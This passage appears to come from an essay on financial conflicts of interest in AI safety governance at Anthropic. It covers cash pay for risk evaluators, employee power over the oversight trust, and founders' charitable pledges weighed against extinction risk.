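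One proposal is to pay risk evaluators only in cash. If a company has 100 evaluators who each receive $600,000 a year in shares, replacing the shares with cash would cost $60 million a year, which Anthropic could easily afford.

The main objection to paying evaluators differently is that colleagues may take a warning more seriously when the person giving it has something to lose by doing so. Evaluators might also come to seem like outsiders. Neither problem should matter if managers decide in advance how to respond to a bad test result and then follow through, but few companies are that disciplined. Even so, it seems better for evaluators to give accurate warnings, which managers might ignore, than to gain managers' trust but soften the warnings.

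Paying in cash would fix only part of the problem, because the executives who receive the warning would still own shares. A company could also make everyone's shares harder to sell for five or ten years, which would address Bebchuk and colleagues' complaint about bankers cashing out. That wouldn't help if staff sincerely underestimate a danger.

Anthropic's employees also have some formal power. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. If so, people with large financial stakes in the company could override the only body whose members have none. They might have good reason to, for example if the trustees proved incompetent. But they would find it hardest to judge fairly in a dispute over an expensive delay.

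### Giving the money away

24/7 Wall St. valued the founders' combined holdings at $138.9 billion at the listing price, so the 80% they have promised to give away was worth about $111 billion. Their pledges are not binding and do not specify when the founders will give the money or to whom.

Shareholders can sometimes give shares away and keep the votes attached to them. Dario Amodei has put 4.6 million shares into donor-advised funds, accounts that hold money for charity, and still votes them, according to Lichtenberg. The shares were worth about $380 million at the listing price, a small part of what he has promised to give.

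A pledge to donate wealth could give a founder a new reason to take risks. If a release raised Anthropic's value by 1%, the founders would have about $1.1 billion more to give away. If a good charity can save a life for $5,000, that money could save about 220,000 lives. An altruistic founder might be more reluctant to give that up than a selfish founder would be to give up extra wealth she'll never spend.

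But even a small increase in the risk of extinction would outweigh 220,000 lives. A release that added 0.1 percentage points to that risk would kill 8.3 million people on average, so the founder should refuse it. By this arithmetic, she should accept only if the release added less than about 0.003 percentage points. Nobody can measure a risk that small, and a founder who wants to give the money away may be as tempted to underestimate it as one who wants to keep it.
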